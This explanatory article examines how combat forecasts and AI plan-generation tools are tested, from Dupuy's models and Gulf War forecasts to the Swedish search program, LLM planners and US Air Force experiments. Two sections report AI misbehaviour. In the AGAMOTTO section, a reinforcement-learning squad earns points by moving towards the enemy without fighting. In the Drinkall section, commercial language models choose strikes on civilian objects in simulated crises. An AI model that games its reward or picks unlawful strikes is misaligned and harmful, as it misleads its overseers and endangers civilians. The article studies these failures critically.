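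Suppose a tool gives each of 20 attacks a 70% chance of success, and 10 succeed. Each success adds (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. The tool's score is the average, 0.29. Somebody who knew nothing about war would have done better by saying "50%" every time, which scores 0.25. If 14 of the attacks had succeeded, the tool would have scored 0.21.

A tool with better discrimination could have scored much better on the same 20 attacks. If it had given an 80% chance of success to ten of them, of which eight succeeded, and a 20% chance to the other ten, of which two succeeded, its score would be 0.16.

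The Brier score also penalises exaggerated confidence, which a count of correct predictions can't detect. Suppose a large number of attacks each have a true 60% chance of success, and one tool puts the chance at 60% while another puts it at 90%. Both predict success every time, so they are right equally often, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.24 and the second a worse score of 0.33. On average, a forecaster scores best by giving the true chance.

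Twenty battles is a very small sample, however. If every attack really had a 70% chance of success and the results were independent, 10 or fewer would succeed about one time in 20. The tool that scored 0.29 is therefore probably bad, but its score may be due to chance. Ten successes in 20 attacks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%. With 100 successes in 200 attacks, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%, and 70% is no longer plausible. Few armies will ever have 200 recent attacks similar enough to compare, so testers use old wars.

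### How Dupuy's model did

Probasco and colleagues warn that few combat models have been adequately checked, a claim they base on a 2022 literature review by Gerardo Minguela-Castro and two co-authors. Dupuy's models are an exception, and their record shows what a serious attempt to check a model looks like.

Most of the 149 engagements behind his first model were large. Only 16 involved a side of fewer than 5,000 people, and only one a side of fewer than 2,000, so they provide very little evidence of how well the model would forecast an attack by 600 soldiers on a village. Lawrence argued that validating a model for one size of battle doesn't validate it for another, and tested the successor on 76 smaller fights from 1918 to 1983.

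The testers ran every battle through the model twice. In the first run, they assumed that both sides had equally good troops, and the model predicted the right result 68% of the time. In the second, they gave one side a combat effectiveness value, Dupuy's multiplier for troop quality, and the figure rose to 84%. Only the first figure comes from a test, because in the second run the testers chose the value that best explained each battle's known result, then applied it to the same battle. Lawrence was open about this, and wrote that the exercise would be meaningless unless the values stayed fairly consistent from one battle to the next.

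The first-run figure looks weaker when compared with the simplest rule's results. The last two columns below show how often each method was right. The row for later wars was calculated by subtraction from Lawrence's figures.

| Battles | Number | "The larger side wins" | Model, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 74% | 57% |
| Second World War and later | 53 | 64% | 74% |
| All | 76 | 67% | 68% |

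Over the whole set, the model beat the rule by one battle. It got about five more battles right than the rule on the later wars, which Dupuy had designed it for, but did worse than the rule on the First World War, which he had not. Five battles in 53 is encouraging but could easily be luck. The model was also at a disadvantage because it could predict a draw, which counted as wrong if either side had won.

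The rule's accuracy varies widely. The larger side won 87% of the Second World War battles in the set but only 47% of those after 1945. The political scientist Stephen Biddle made a similar criticism of force ratios in *Military Power* (2004). The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises the book as sorting explanations of victory into numbers, technology and "force employment", meaning how an army uses what it has. Biddle compared standard measures of material strength with the historical record and found them little better than a coin toss at picking winners. He concluded that force employment matters at least as much as material strength. Numbers can predict well in some wars, as they did in the Second World War, but a staff can't know beforehand whether its own war is one of them.

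Lawrence suspected that the choice of battles explained some of the differences between periods. The researchers had used whatever engagements colleagues had already compiled, and had to estimate some enemy strengths because the archives were closed. They also worked for the institute that sold the model, although nobody there had asked for the test and they published the results in full. Before the test, they multiplied all First World War losses by four because they knew the model would otherwise fit badly, and they reclassified some anti-tank weapons in the Falklands battles after earlier experience with the battle of Goose Green.

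The Falklands War of 1982 gives the best evidence that the troop-quality values are meaningful. In the first run, the model forecast draws at Goose Green and Two Sisters and Argentine victories at Mount Longdon and Tumbledown, but the British won all four. To reproduce those results, the British values had to be set to 2.4, 1.7, 2.3 and 1.9 respectively. An analyst who had taken the 2.4 from Goose Green and applied it to the other three battles, fought about two weeks later, would have correctly forecast British victories, since each required a lower value. That would have been a real forecast, though of only three battles between the same two armies.

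The values varied much more in 1918. The database lists two American attacks as West Wood I and West Wood II. To match the result of the first, German troops had to be rated 2.3 times as good as the Americans in the model, while matching the second required rating American troops 1.4 times as good as the Germans. A commander who used the first value to forecast the second attack would have been badly misled.

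Casualties were harder to predict than winners. The Dupuy Institute's *TDI and the TNDM* reprints the final scores, which include corrections for very short battles and for armies that put the mission far above their soldiers' lives. The attacker's predicted losses were within five percentage points of the real ones in 60% to 75% of battles, depending on the period. For the battalion outside the village, five points means 30 soldiers. The night plan and the armoured plan differed by only 15 expected casualties, so a prediction could be off by twice that difference and the testers would still count it as a good fit. Some of the error would affect both plans alike and cancel out, but the test doesn't show how much. The corrections were also based partly on the battles used to check them, so the scores overstate the model's accuracy.

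### The Crete test

*Automated Support for Battle Operational–Strategic Decision-Making*, also by Minguela-Castro and two colleagues, calls its study of the 1941 invasion of Crete an empirical validation. Besides the close fit to daily strengths, the paper gives the Allies a 20% chance of repelling the attack, which looks like a proper forecast, and the Germans did take the island.

The 20% comes from a curve fitted to earlier battles, which takes the attacker's advantage in numbers and killing power as its input. With 25,000 Germans and 40,550 Allied troops, the formula gives the paper's figure only if it uses the killing rates that an earlier study had calculated for Crete itself. Those rates make each German more than six times as deadly as each defender. Nobody could have known them before the landing, and without them the Allies would have been the favourites because they had more troops.

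The paper also concludes that the Allies should have fortified the island. It represents fortification by multiplying the Allied force by 1.5, and the simulated invasion then fails. This may well be good advice, but the Allies never tried it, so there is no real result to compare it with. Any test of a recommended plan has this difficulty, because the commander carries out only one plan and the forecasts for the others can't be checked against a real outcome.

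### The Gulf War of 1991

Forecasts published before a war avoid most of these problems, because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American planners and academics spent five months estimating how many casualties the US would suffer in driving the Iraqis out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collected most of the figures below. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020), a study by a US Army major, gives the estimate made by Dupuy's own company. Casualties here are Americans killed or wounded.

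| Forecaster | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Medical staff of US Central Command, December 1990 | Military planning | 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed |
| US Army personnel planners, February 1991 | Military planning | 20,000 casualties in the first five days |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Loss rates from earlier wars | 4,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | Combat model | 3,000 to 16,000 casualties |
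| Trevor Dupuy, December 1990 to January 1991 | Combat model | 3,337 casualties |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgement without a model | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
| **Outcome** | | **148 killed in action and 467 wounded** |

The military's figure of 20,000 was more than 30 times too high, and Dupuy's, which he took the risk of publishing, was about five times too high. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), the real total fell below even the lowest range he had given, with a margin of 50% either way. Yet the institute's *Predictions* (2017) counts the Gulf War as one of three wars whose casualty rates the institute predicted correctly.

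Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, correctly forecast "fewer than 1,000 killed", but this was easier to satisfy than a single number because it would have been right with 10 dead or with 990. The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) found both forecasters claiming success within days of the ceasefire. They could both do so because nobody had agreed beforehand how close a forecast had to be to count as a success.

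Some of the military estimates should also be judged less harshly. The earliest ones probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps. The Bush administration approved a wide flanking attack with two corps instead, partly because it feared heavy casualties. A high forecast that leads a commander to drop a dangerous plan may have been correct and useful, even though it looks like a blunder afterwards. This doesn't excuse the personnel planners, who in mid-February, long after the plan had changed, were still forecasting 20,000 casualties in five days.

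### What went wrong in 1991

A bad forecast can come from wrong facts, from a model that combines the facts badly, or from wrong assumptions about how willing and able people are to fight. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one caused the error.

Dupuy's troop numbers were wrong. He put Iraq's strength in and near Kuwait at 480,000 and the American-led coalition's at 435,000. A later US Air Force survey put the Iraqi number in January at about 336,000, because units were below strength and many soldiers were on leave. Desertion and bombing then cut it to between 200,000 and 220,000 before the ground attack began. The coalition had about 540,000 troops, so the attackers, whom Dupuy had modelled as slightly outnumbered, had roughly two and a half times as many soldiers as the defenders.

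The model and its assumptions also contributed to the error. In a March 1991 review, Dupuy named three mistakes: he had underestimated what the air campaign would do to Iraqi ground forces, had not allowed for the surprise of the attack, and had underrated the coalition's advantage in fighting quality. His revised calculation gave just under 500 casualties for the ground war, close to the real figure. This is only weak evidence that the equations were sound and the inputs were at fault, because he chose the new inputs after he knew the real figure and his review didn't say exactly what they were.

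Correcting one input at a time and rerunning the forecast separates the errors more cleanly. An analyst could start by putting in the true troop numbers. Poor intelligence was the main problem if the forecast then comes close to the outcome, but if it stays far off, the fault lies in the model or in its assumptions about people. Dupuy's method can't separate the errors much further, because his effectiveness value includes any remaining error as if it were troop quality.

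Epstein's model predicted at least 1,049 American dead even in its best case. When the Los Angeles Times (1991) asked him about this, he replied, "The Iraqis didn't resist." That is a fair defence of the equations, but a commander wants to know what will happen, which depends partly on whether the enemy will resist. Even after the war, this question received surprisingly little attention. *The Perfect Enemy* points out that several well-known accounts of the American victory hardly mention Iraqi morale.

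Overestimating casualties also caused problems. Anderson argues that it made planners put medical support ahead of combat power when transport was limited. In the Dupuy Institute's *Two books*, Lawrence repeats a story he heard in a meeting, that the Army staff doubled the ammunition requirement its models produced and ended up shipping at least ten times what the war needed. The story is second-hand, but it shows how a cautious staff can add its own margin to a model's estimate that is already too high.

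### Kyiv in 2022

The best-known recent forecast of a battle failed in the other direction. In early February 2022, according to Fox News, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. He put the death toll at 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers. Russia invaded on 24 February, but Kyiv held, and by early April the Russians had left the region around it. In late March, a NATO official estimated that between 7,000 and 15,000 Russian soldiers had died in the first four weeks.

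Nobody can score Milley's forecast as worded, because "could fall" doesn't give a probability. A general who thought the chance was 30% and one who thought it was 95% might both have said it. If Milley meant 90%, the Brier score is 0.81, and if he meant 30%, it is 0.09.

The data were unusually good this time. American intelligence had followed the Russian build-up for months and had publicly warned of an invasion. Forecasters erred mostly in their assumptions about the two armies. In March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, which he called a bad assessment on his part. Forecasters had also expected the Russian army to supply and coordinate its columns far better than it did.

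Most forecasters expected too much of the defenders in 1991 and too little in 2022, so a staff can't correct its forecasts by always adjusting them in one direction. Doctrine is little help either. The Dupuy Institute notes that a US Army planning manual lists morale and the quality of leaders among the things staffs should take into account, but gives no detail on how to measure them. If software requires a morale score, someone will enter one, and the forecast will depend on it even if that person had no basis for it.

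### Scarce, skewed and false data

More computing power helps little here, because most of the difficulty comes from a shortage of data. Wars are rare, and few battles have been fought between well-documented modern armies. Even for uprisings, Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most a few hundred past cases. When cases are this scarce, they think traditional intelligence analysis is more useful than a trained model, because an analyst can use knowledge of the particular situation that is missing from the data.

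The available data are uneven. A unit with poor radios hardly appears in them, while a single drone over one road may supply half the reports on the map. A program that counts reports will then show most of the enemy on that road. The commander may not notice the error, particularly if everyone expected the enemy to be there.

Deception is worse, because the errors are deliberate. The defenders of the village might light stoves in empty houses and hide their best platoon in a barn. A forecast should account for this uncertainty. Suppose the armoured plan has an 85% chance of success against 100 defenders but only 40% against 200, and the intelligence officer is 80% sure that the lower number is right. The forecast should then be 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40%, or 76%. Many tools would assume the most likely number of defenders and display 85%.

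Tests on historical battles tend to hide this problem because they use enemy strengths that historians established from archives after the war. A commander has only the estimate available that evening, so the test is easier than the conditions in which the model will be used. In 1991, the wartime estimate was 480,000 Iraqi troops, while the later figure was 336,000, before the bombing had any effect. A fair test would use the intelligence estimates that staffs had at the time, including their mistakes, but armies rarely publish them.

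### When the next battle is different

A model may pass its test and still fail in use because war has changed since the test battles took place. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Probasco and colleagues cite models that had predicted shopping and traffic well but began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They warn that in other cases users may not notice that performance has dropped.

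War changes gradually as well as suddenly. Yigit's *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* reports that daily casualty rates fell steadily over the past four centuries while armies spread their soldiers more thinly. A model that learned a typical loss rate from Napoleon's battles would overestimate losses in 1944. Today's models may be similarly out of date. *Applying complex adaptive systems research results to combat* (Koehler, Bricio-Neto and colleagues, 2026) argues that military models have become more detailed but have not really moved beyond Lanchester's early twentieth-century picture of two forces colliding, and that modern war needs new models.

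There is no agreed measure of how similar two battles are, so the staff has to compare them feature by feature. If the battalion were considering the model that Lawrence tested, the size of its force would not be a concern, since most of the 76 fights were about as small. Darkness would not be a concern either, because 19 of the fights took place at night and Lawrence found no sign that the model's mistakes were concentrated in those. The short time limit is more worrying, because his correction for brief battles came from only seven engagements, all from the First World War. The newest of the 76 fights dates from 1983, so none involved cheap drones that can watch every path through the woods, and the test can't show how well the model accounts for them. The night plan depends on reaching the village unseen, so a commander should treat its forecast as close to a guess.

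### The part nobody can predict

The Brier score can measure how much an enemy's undecided choice worsens a forecast. Suppose the enemy commander has a reserve company and is equally likely to send it to the village or keep it back. The attack has a 90% chance of success if the reserve stays away and 30% if it comes. Before the enemy decides, the best possible forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the battalion could learn the decision in time, the expected score would fall to 0.15. Better software can't provide that improvement before the enemy commander decides, but a scout watching the reserve's vehicles might make it possible an hour later.

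A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly matched the battles were. A tool that scores 0.24 on evenly matched battles may be doing as well as anyone could, while another may score a better 0.10 only because its battles were one-sided and easy to predict. Comparing tools by their scores is meaningful only when they have forecast the same battles.

The enemy can also create uncertainty on purpose. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move with guessing an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors. A player who follows a pattern loses to someone who spots it, so a sensible player avoids patterns. If the defenders learn that the attacker's software favours the woods on dark nights, they can put a machine gun there.

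### Is the model better than the staff alone?

Commanders may still be better off using a model with many faults than relying on the judgement of tired officers, who also work from few cases and can also be deceived. Anderson makes this argument and cites psychological research in which simple statistical models outperformed overconfident experts. He also cites Philip Tetlock, a political scientist whose long forecasting studies found that the average expert predicted political and economic events about as accurately as random guessing. Tetlock himself expects people and models to do best together.

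The research is a good reason to distrust unaided judgement, but it mostly concerns other subjects. Forecasts of the Gulf War can be used to support either side of the argument. The most accurate one in the table came from Mearsheimer, a scholar who didn't use a model, and Dupuy's model did much better than the Army's planners. But other experts who relied on judgement did very badly. The Los Angeles Times reported that one Washington research group had predicted at least 10,000 deaths in a 12-week drive to Baghdad. With so many people guessing, somebody was likely to come close, and one war can't show whether Mearsheimer was just lucky.

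To settle the matter, testers would have to compare forecasts of the same battles from staffs working alone, the model alone, staffs using the model, and a simple rule. They would have to base all the forecasts on the same intelligence, including its mistakes, and record the probabilities before the fighting started. Testers should choose at random which staffs get the model, because otherwise the keenest and perhaps most capable officers will volunteer for it. None of the tests described here did this. Lawrence compared his model with a rule about numbers and would have liked to compare it with another model, but he had no officers' forecasts.

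Such a test would have to be large. If the model's Brier score is better than the staffs' by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from battle to battle with a standard deviation of 0.1, the testers would need about 200 battles for a good chance of detecting the advantage. They could use the mock battles that large training centres stage all year against an opposing force that tries to win. The results would not carry over fully to real combat, where soldiers have performed at as little as a tenth of their level in exercises, but they would show whether officers forecast better with the software than without it in mock battles.

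## Generating and ranking plans with AI

A plan-generating system produces candidate courses of action, forecasts the outcome of each and ranks them from best to worst. It has all the weaknesses of a combat forecast, and when it compares thousands of plans, it also tends to rank highest those whose chances of success it overestimates.

### From an order to a ranked list

The staff must turn an order such as "take the village by dawn so that the brigade can cross the bridge" into a goal the program can measure and limits it can check. For the battalion, the goal might be to have friendly soldiers in every part of the village at 06:00, and one limit might be that no shells land within 200 metres of the bridge. The staff also supplies a list of units with their positions, speeds and fighting strength, and a map, which the program reduces to a network of places and routes with travel times. The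 enemy's positions and likely moves come from the intelligence officer's estimate.

Software could help with this preparation too. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design in which a language model reads the plan from headquarters while other programs interpret images and reports about the ground and the enemy. They describe the design but do not test it. They warn that an inaccurate estimate of the enemy's intentions can ruin the plans built on it, however good the rest of the system is.

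The program then generates plans. Even a small force has too many options to examine one by one. If each of nine platoons of about 30 soldiers can go to any of ten places, there are a billion possible arrangements, even without varying the starting time. The program therefore simulates a few hundred plans, scores each result on things like ground held and soldiers lost, keeps the best plans and tries variations on them. It then ranks the plans by score. Finally, it has to give an officer some idea of why the top plan ranked first, for example by replaying the simulated battle.

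### Searching with loss tables from a manual

Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency describe all these steps in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system. Their program positions up to 16 platoons to stop 16 enemy platoons advancing across Rådmansö, near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. They mark 14 places where the two sides might fight, which allows about two billion billion arrangements of 16 platoons.

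The program starts with 256 plans, spread evenly over the possible arrangements of platoons. It makes some new plans by taking a good one and moving one platoon, usually to a nearby place. It makes others by combining two good plans, taking each platoon's position from one or the other at random. It adds each new plan to the group and discards the worst. It stops when the 40 best plans have not changed for 17 rounds. For ten platoons, it examines about 4,500 plans, which takes on average 456 seconds on twelve processor cores.

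To score a plan, the program moves both sides through the network. When they meet, it compares their strengths and looks up the losses in tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, which also produced the Army's force-ratio calculator. A unit drops out when it falls to 30% of its original strength. The program ignores terrain and weather. It then calculates

score = enemy strength remaining + 0.2 × own strength lost − 0.1 × enemy strength destroyed

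The plan with the lowest score ranks first. Destroying one more unit of enemy strength lowers the score by 1.1, because it also reduces the enemy strength remaining, while losing one unit of friendly strength raises it by only 0.2. The program will therefore trade up to 5.5 units of friendly strength for one of the enemy's. These weights serve the same purpose as V, the value the commander put on holding the village, but here the researchers chose them, and they explain the order of their priorities but not the numbers. A commander who needed the same platoons for another battle the next day would want a much heavier penalty for losses, and one defending a populated area would want a term for civilians, which the formula lacks.

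In the simulation, seven well-placed platoons were enough to stop all 16 enemy platoons. The best plan sent one infantry platoon forward to delay the enemy and grouped five others where the main fight would happen. The defenders succeeded partly because the simulated enemy platoons follow routes recorded during a 2003 demonstration, whatever happens to the rest of their force. This lets the defenders beat them a few at a time. A real enemy commander who lost the first platoons would probably change the plan.

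Schubert and colleagues' program sensibly groups similar plans and shows the commander the best of each group. A commander shown only the top plan could do little except accept or reject it, and the top ten might be almost identical. With seven platoons, the program found 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan. The groups also show whether a plan is fragile. If a plan wins but nearly all the plans most like it lose, one platoon taking a wrong turning could lose the battle. The researchers have not tested the display with officers, and they list how the system and decision-maker interact as an open question.

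### A simulator attached to command software

The Swedish program treats a platoon as a number moving between boxes. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype that simulates individual soldiers instead. It connects a combat simulator to the Tactical Assault Kit, map software that American forces already use widely. Corbett, of the US Army Cyber Institute, wants leaders of small units to be able to simulate a plan on a model of the actual terrain before they carry it out.

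The first of its two functions is to rehearse a plan a leader has already made. The leader draws a route on the map, and a simulated squad of about ten soldiers follows it through a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in California. This worked in early trials, and it can give the leader an idea of travel times and the ranges at which shooting would start. But the simulated soldiers can't enter buildings or take cover in them, so the casualty figures for a village fight are hard to believe. They also can't send a scout ahead or call for artillery.

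The second function is meant to find a plan by itself through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Corbett tasked the program with destroying an enemy squad. It gained 5 points for wiping out the squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and lost 5 points if its own squad was wiped out and 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed. It also gained 0.002 points for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy, to guide it across a large map. Each attempt ended after at most 5,000 decisions.

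Corbett trained it in five ways on a desktop computer costing about $4,000 to $5,000:

| Training method | Average points | Training time (minutes) | Enemy kills per attempt | Own losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for curiosity | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual deaths | 2.04 | 211 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

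All five finished within Corbett's six-hour planning limit, but none met his standard for a successful attack. The three with the highest scores never killed anyone. Corbett suspects that training settled too early on a path that was better only than similar ones.

The points system suggests a more specific explanation, because the program could earn about as much by moving closer to the enemy as by fighting. A squad that moved closer at all 5,000 decisions would earn 10 points without firing a shot. Killing ten enemies without losing anyone would earn 9.5 points, plus whatever the squad had collected on the way, and would end the attempt. Under Corbett's list of rewards, the run without the curiosity bonus could have reached 8.20 points with no kills only by moving closer.

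He now proposes to start the training from the leader's own plan and have the program improve it, so that it would not have to explore a huge training area at random. He has not yet tested this, and a study with leaders is still only planned.

### How a search exploits the simulator's errors

A search program can't distinguish a good plan from one that scores well because of an error in the simulator. If an error makes a bad plan look good, a search through thousands of plans is likely to find that plan and rank it first.

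This could happen at several places in the loss tables that Schubert and colleagues print. For example, defenders waiting in prepared positions with twice the attackers' strength lose 10%, while the attackers lose 65%. With three times the attackers' strength, the defenders still lose 10%, but the attackers lose only 30%. If the calculation continues until the attackers are beaten, the stronger defence loses more than twice as much strength as the weaker one. No tactical reason explains this, but a program that follows the tables would gain by keeping a platoon out of the fight.

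Another entry looks like a misprint. When two moving forces run into each other, a side with a 3 to 1 advantage loses 10%, but a side with a 4 to 1 advantage loses 50%. Similar rows have 5% in that position. Schubert and colleagues don't report whether any recommended plan exploited these entries. An officer might not notice if one did, because a platoon held back as a result of the error would look like a sensible reserve on the map.

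Correcting the tables would help, but the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high even when the simulator has no particular flaw. Suppose that 1,000 plans all have a true 60% chance of success, and the simulator's estimate for each is wrong by a random amount, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 76% on average. If a staff compares only three of these plans with the same simulator, the highest estimate will average about 64%, even though the chosen plan is just as likely to succeed.

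The search does help if some plans are better than others. Suppose the true chances also vary around 60% with a standard deviation of five points. The top plan of 1,000 will then have a forecast of about 83% on average, but a true chance of about 71%. The commander gets a plan 11 points better than average but expects one 23 points better. These figures assume that the plans' errors are independent. Similar plans share many errors, so random errors would inflate the top forecast less in a real search, though the forecasts for a whole group of plans could still be badly wrong.

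The exaggeration can change the decision. In the village calculation, V was the number of killed and wounded the commander would accept. With 35 expected casualties and an 83% chance of success, an attack was worthwhile if V was above about 42. If the chance is 71%, V has to be above about 49.

Running the best plan again in the same simulator reduces the effect of luck on its score but doesn't correct the simulator's built-in mistakes. A better check is to run the leading plans in a second simulator built on different assumptions, or to vary the enemy's positions and the loss rates and see which plans still do well. The staff should take the displayed probability from that check, because the search has inflated the original score.

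### Plans drafted by a language model

The Swedish program and AGAMOTTO can choose only among moves that a programmer has defined, but a language model can write a plan without such a list. An officer gives it the order, the units and a description of the ground in ordinary English. The plan can include actions that a network of 14 boxes leaves out, such as warning the villagers by loudspeaker or borrowing a farmer's boat.

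A language model may write a plan with a route that no vehicle can use, because it can produce a plausible plan without working out travel times or fuel. A designer can catch some of these errors by passing the draft to other software that checks distances, simulates the fight and scores the plan. If the language model ranks the plans itself, no formula shows the values it used for a bridge or for the soldiers. It can write an explanation when asked, but that is also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the ranking.

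Gallitelli examines an experimental system of this kind, COA-GPT. He accepts that such software can produce several courses of action quickly and reduce staff workload, but warns against relying too heavily on numerical measures and the algorithm's output. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, applies the idea to much larger headquarters. According to Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft won the contract in March 2025. The project is supposed to use language models to draft plans and orders, and simulations to war-game them, first for the American commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. This describes what the buyers want but gives no evidence of how good the plans are.

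The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Where plans come from | Where the score comes from | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Schubert and colleagues) | Variations on earlier arrangements of platoons | Loss tables and three weighted terms | One simulated scenario, without officers |
| Learning in a simulator (Corbett) | Trial and error by a simulated squad | Points for kills, losses and movement | One village, with no successful attack |
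| Language model (COA-GPT, Thunderforge) | Text generated from an order and a description of the situation | A linked simulator, or the model itself | No comparison with staff plans in the accounts by Gallitelli and Drinkall |

### How language models behave in military scenarios

Drinkall tested whether ordinary commercial models would respect the law of armed conflict when they made the decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world, choosing actions over several turns. He counted how often they attacked civilian objects, which the law forbids, and used an assigned casualty value to measure how much civilian harm they accepted.

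All three models attacked civilian objects in the simulations. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who asked for only one decision at the start of a crisis would miss this increase.

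Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The difference between the models supports this, though the experiment can't show how often a model would recommend an unlawful strike to a real military staff. He tested models without the adaptations a military supplier might make, and he had them act as governments rather than advise a battalion. A developer could also remove obviously civilian targets from the options. That would help less with a power station or a bridge that serves both soldiers and civilians, because the lawfulness of attacking it depends on the circumstances.

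All three models are now old. Park and colleagues mention later experiments in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models played opposing national leaders and worked out strategies against each other. Sustaining such a game doesn't show that a model gives lawful or sound advice. The newer models need the same legal test, because neither their greater ability nor the older models' poor results can establish how they would behave.

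Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same order could produce the night plan in one run and the armoured plan in the next. This variation is helpful when a staff wants a range of ideas, but it makes a ranking less reliable. Claude 3's casualty figures in *BattleAgent* varied in the same way. A buyer can test a planning tool's consistency by submitting the same order 20 times, then submitting reworded versions with the same meaning, and counting how often the first-ranked plan changes.

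To keep a model from relying on its training data about a famous battle, testers can change the names, dates and map, and then alter one fact that should affect the plan. For example, if the river in front of the enemy freezes, a crossing that was impossible becomes possible. A model that reasons about causes should reconsider its plan when the river freezes, but not when only the river's name changes. One that matches the description to a battle in its training data may do the opposite.

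### The US Air Force's experiments

The best-known comparisons between planning software and people come from a US Air Force series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and a team of military programmers write tools during a two-week event. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then work through simulated problems. Breaking Defense reported that in the first round, in 2025, the tools doubled the number of problems crews could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions, and that machine errors were on par with human errors.

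In the second round, in July 2025, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. This is the figure people quote most, but the tools had a much narrower task than planning a battle. They had to list and rank the weapons that could destroy an already identified target.

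More than 6,000 solutions to 20 targeting problems is about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read those for one target. In practice, officers will look at the top few, so the error rate among those matters most. The Air Force published only overall error rates, which it described as similar to people's. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 options for each target would be unusable. Officials said that a single correction would have raised the tool's validity rate to over 90%.

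Accounts of the second round differ in tone. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the tools made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That works out at 400 times as many plans per minute, but he added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example of the subtle mistakes involved, in which a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons without allowing for the weather. A tired officer could easily approve such a plan.

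The third round, in September 2025, came closer to real planning. American, Canadian and British crews had to work out whole sequences of action, such as how to protect a drifting Navy ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the results for this round. The table sets them beside the figures already given for the second round and one officer's estimate from MASH, a later experiment:

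| Experiment | People without the tools | Software or people using it | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable | Less than a minute | 97% of the best tool's plans viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time, by one officer's estimate | No figure in the official account |

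The gap between 97% and 48% is less decisive than it looks, because the 97% is for the best of the tools while the 48% is for human performance as a whole. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates its quality, just as picking the top plan from a simulator does. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

The experiment was also harder for the crews than their normal work. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers deliberately put them under pressure and gave them problems outside their usual training. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and often forgot parts of it. The company behind the 97% had reformatted all its data and converted the written guidance into a form its program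 could use. A battalion at war might have nobody to do that, and its reports about the enemy would be incomplete and contradictory.

The Air Force scored the plans itself. It had an interest in a good result because it ran the programme and wants such tools, though its officers also volunteered most of the caveats. Henley doesn't explain how the assessors defined "viable and tactically valid", how many plans they judged or whether they knew which ones came from software. The term presumably means that a competent officer could carry out the plan. It doesn't mean that the plan would succeed, and the published results don't include any plan that was tried in a real operation. Weather entered the experiment only through cards that the staff used to announce events such as a closed airfield.

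Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is good evidence that software can produce a workable air plan much faster than a crew facing unfamiliar problems. One participant described some of the output as "80% solutions", which gave her something to build on. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating a course of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan a unit could execute.

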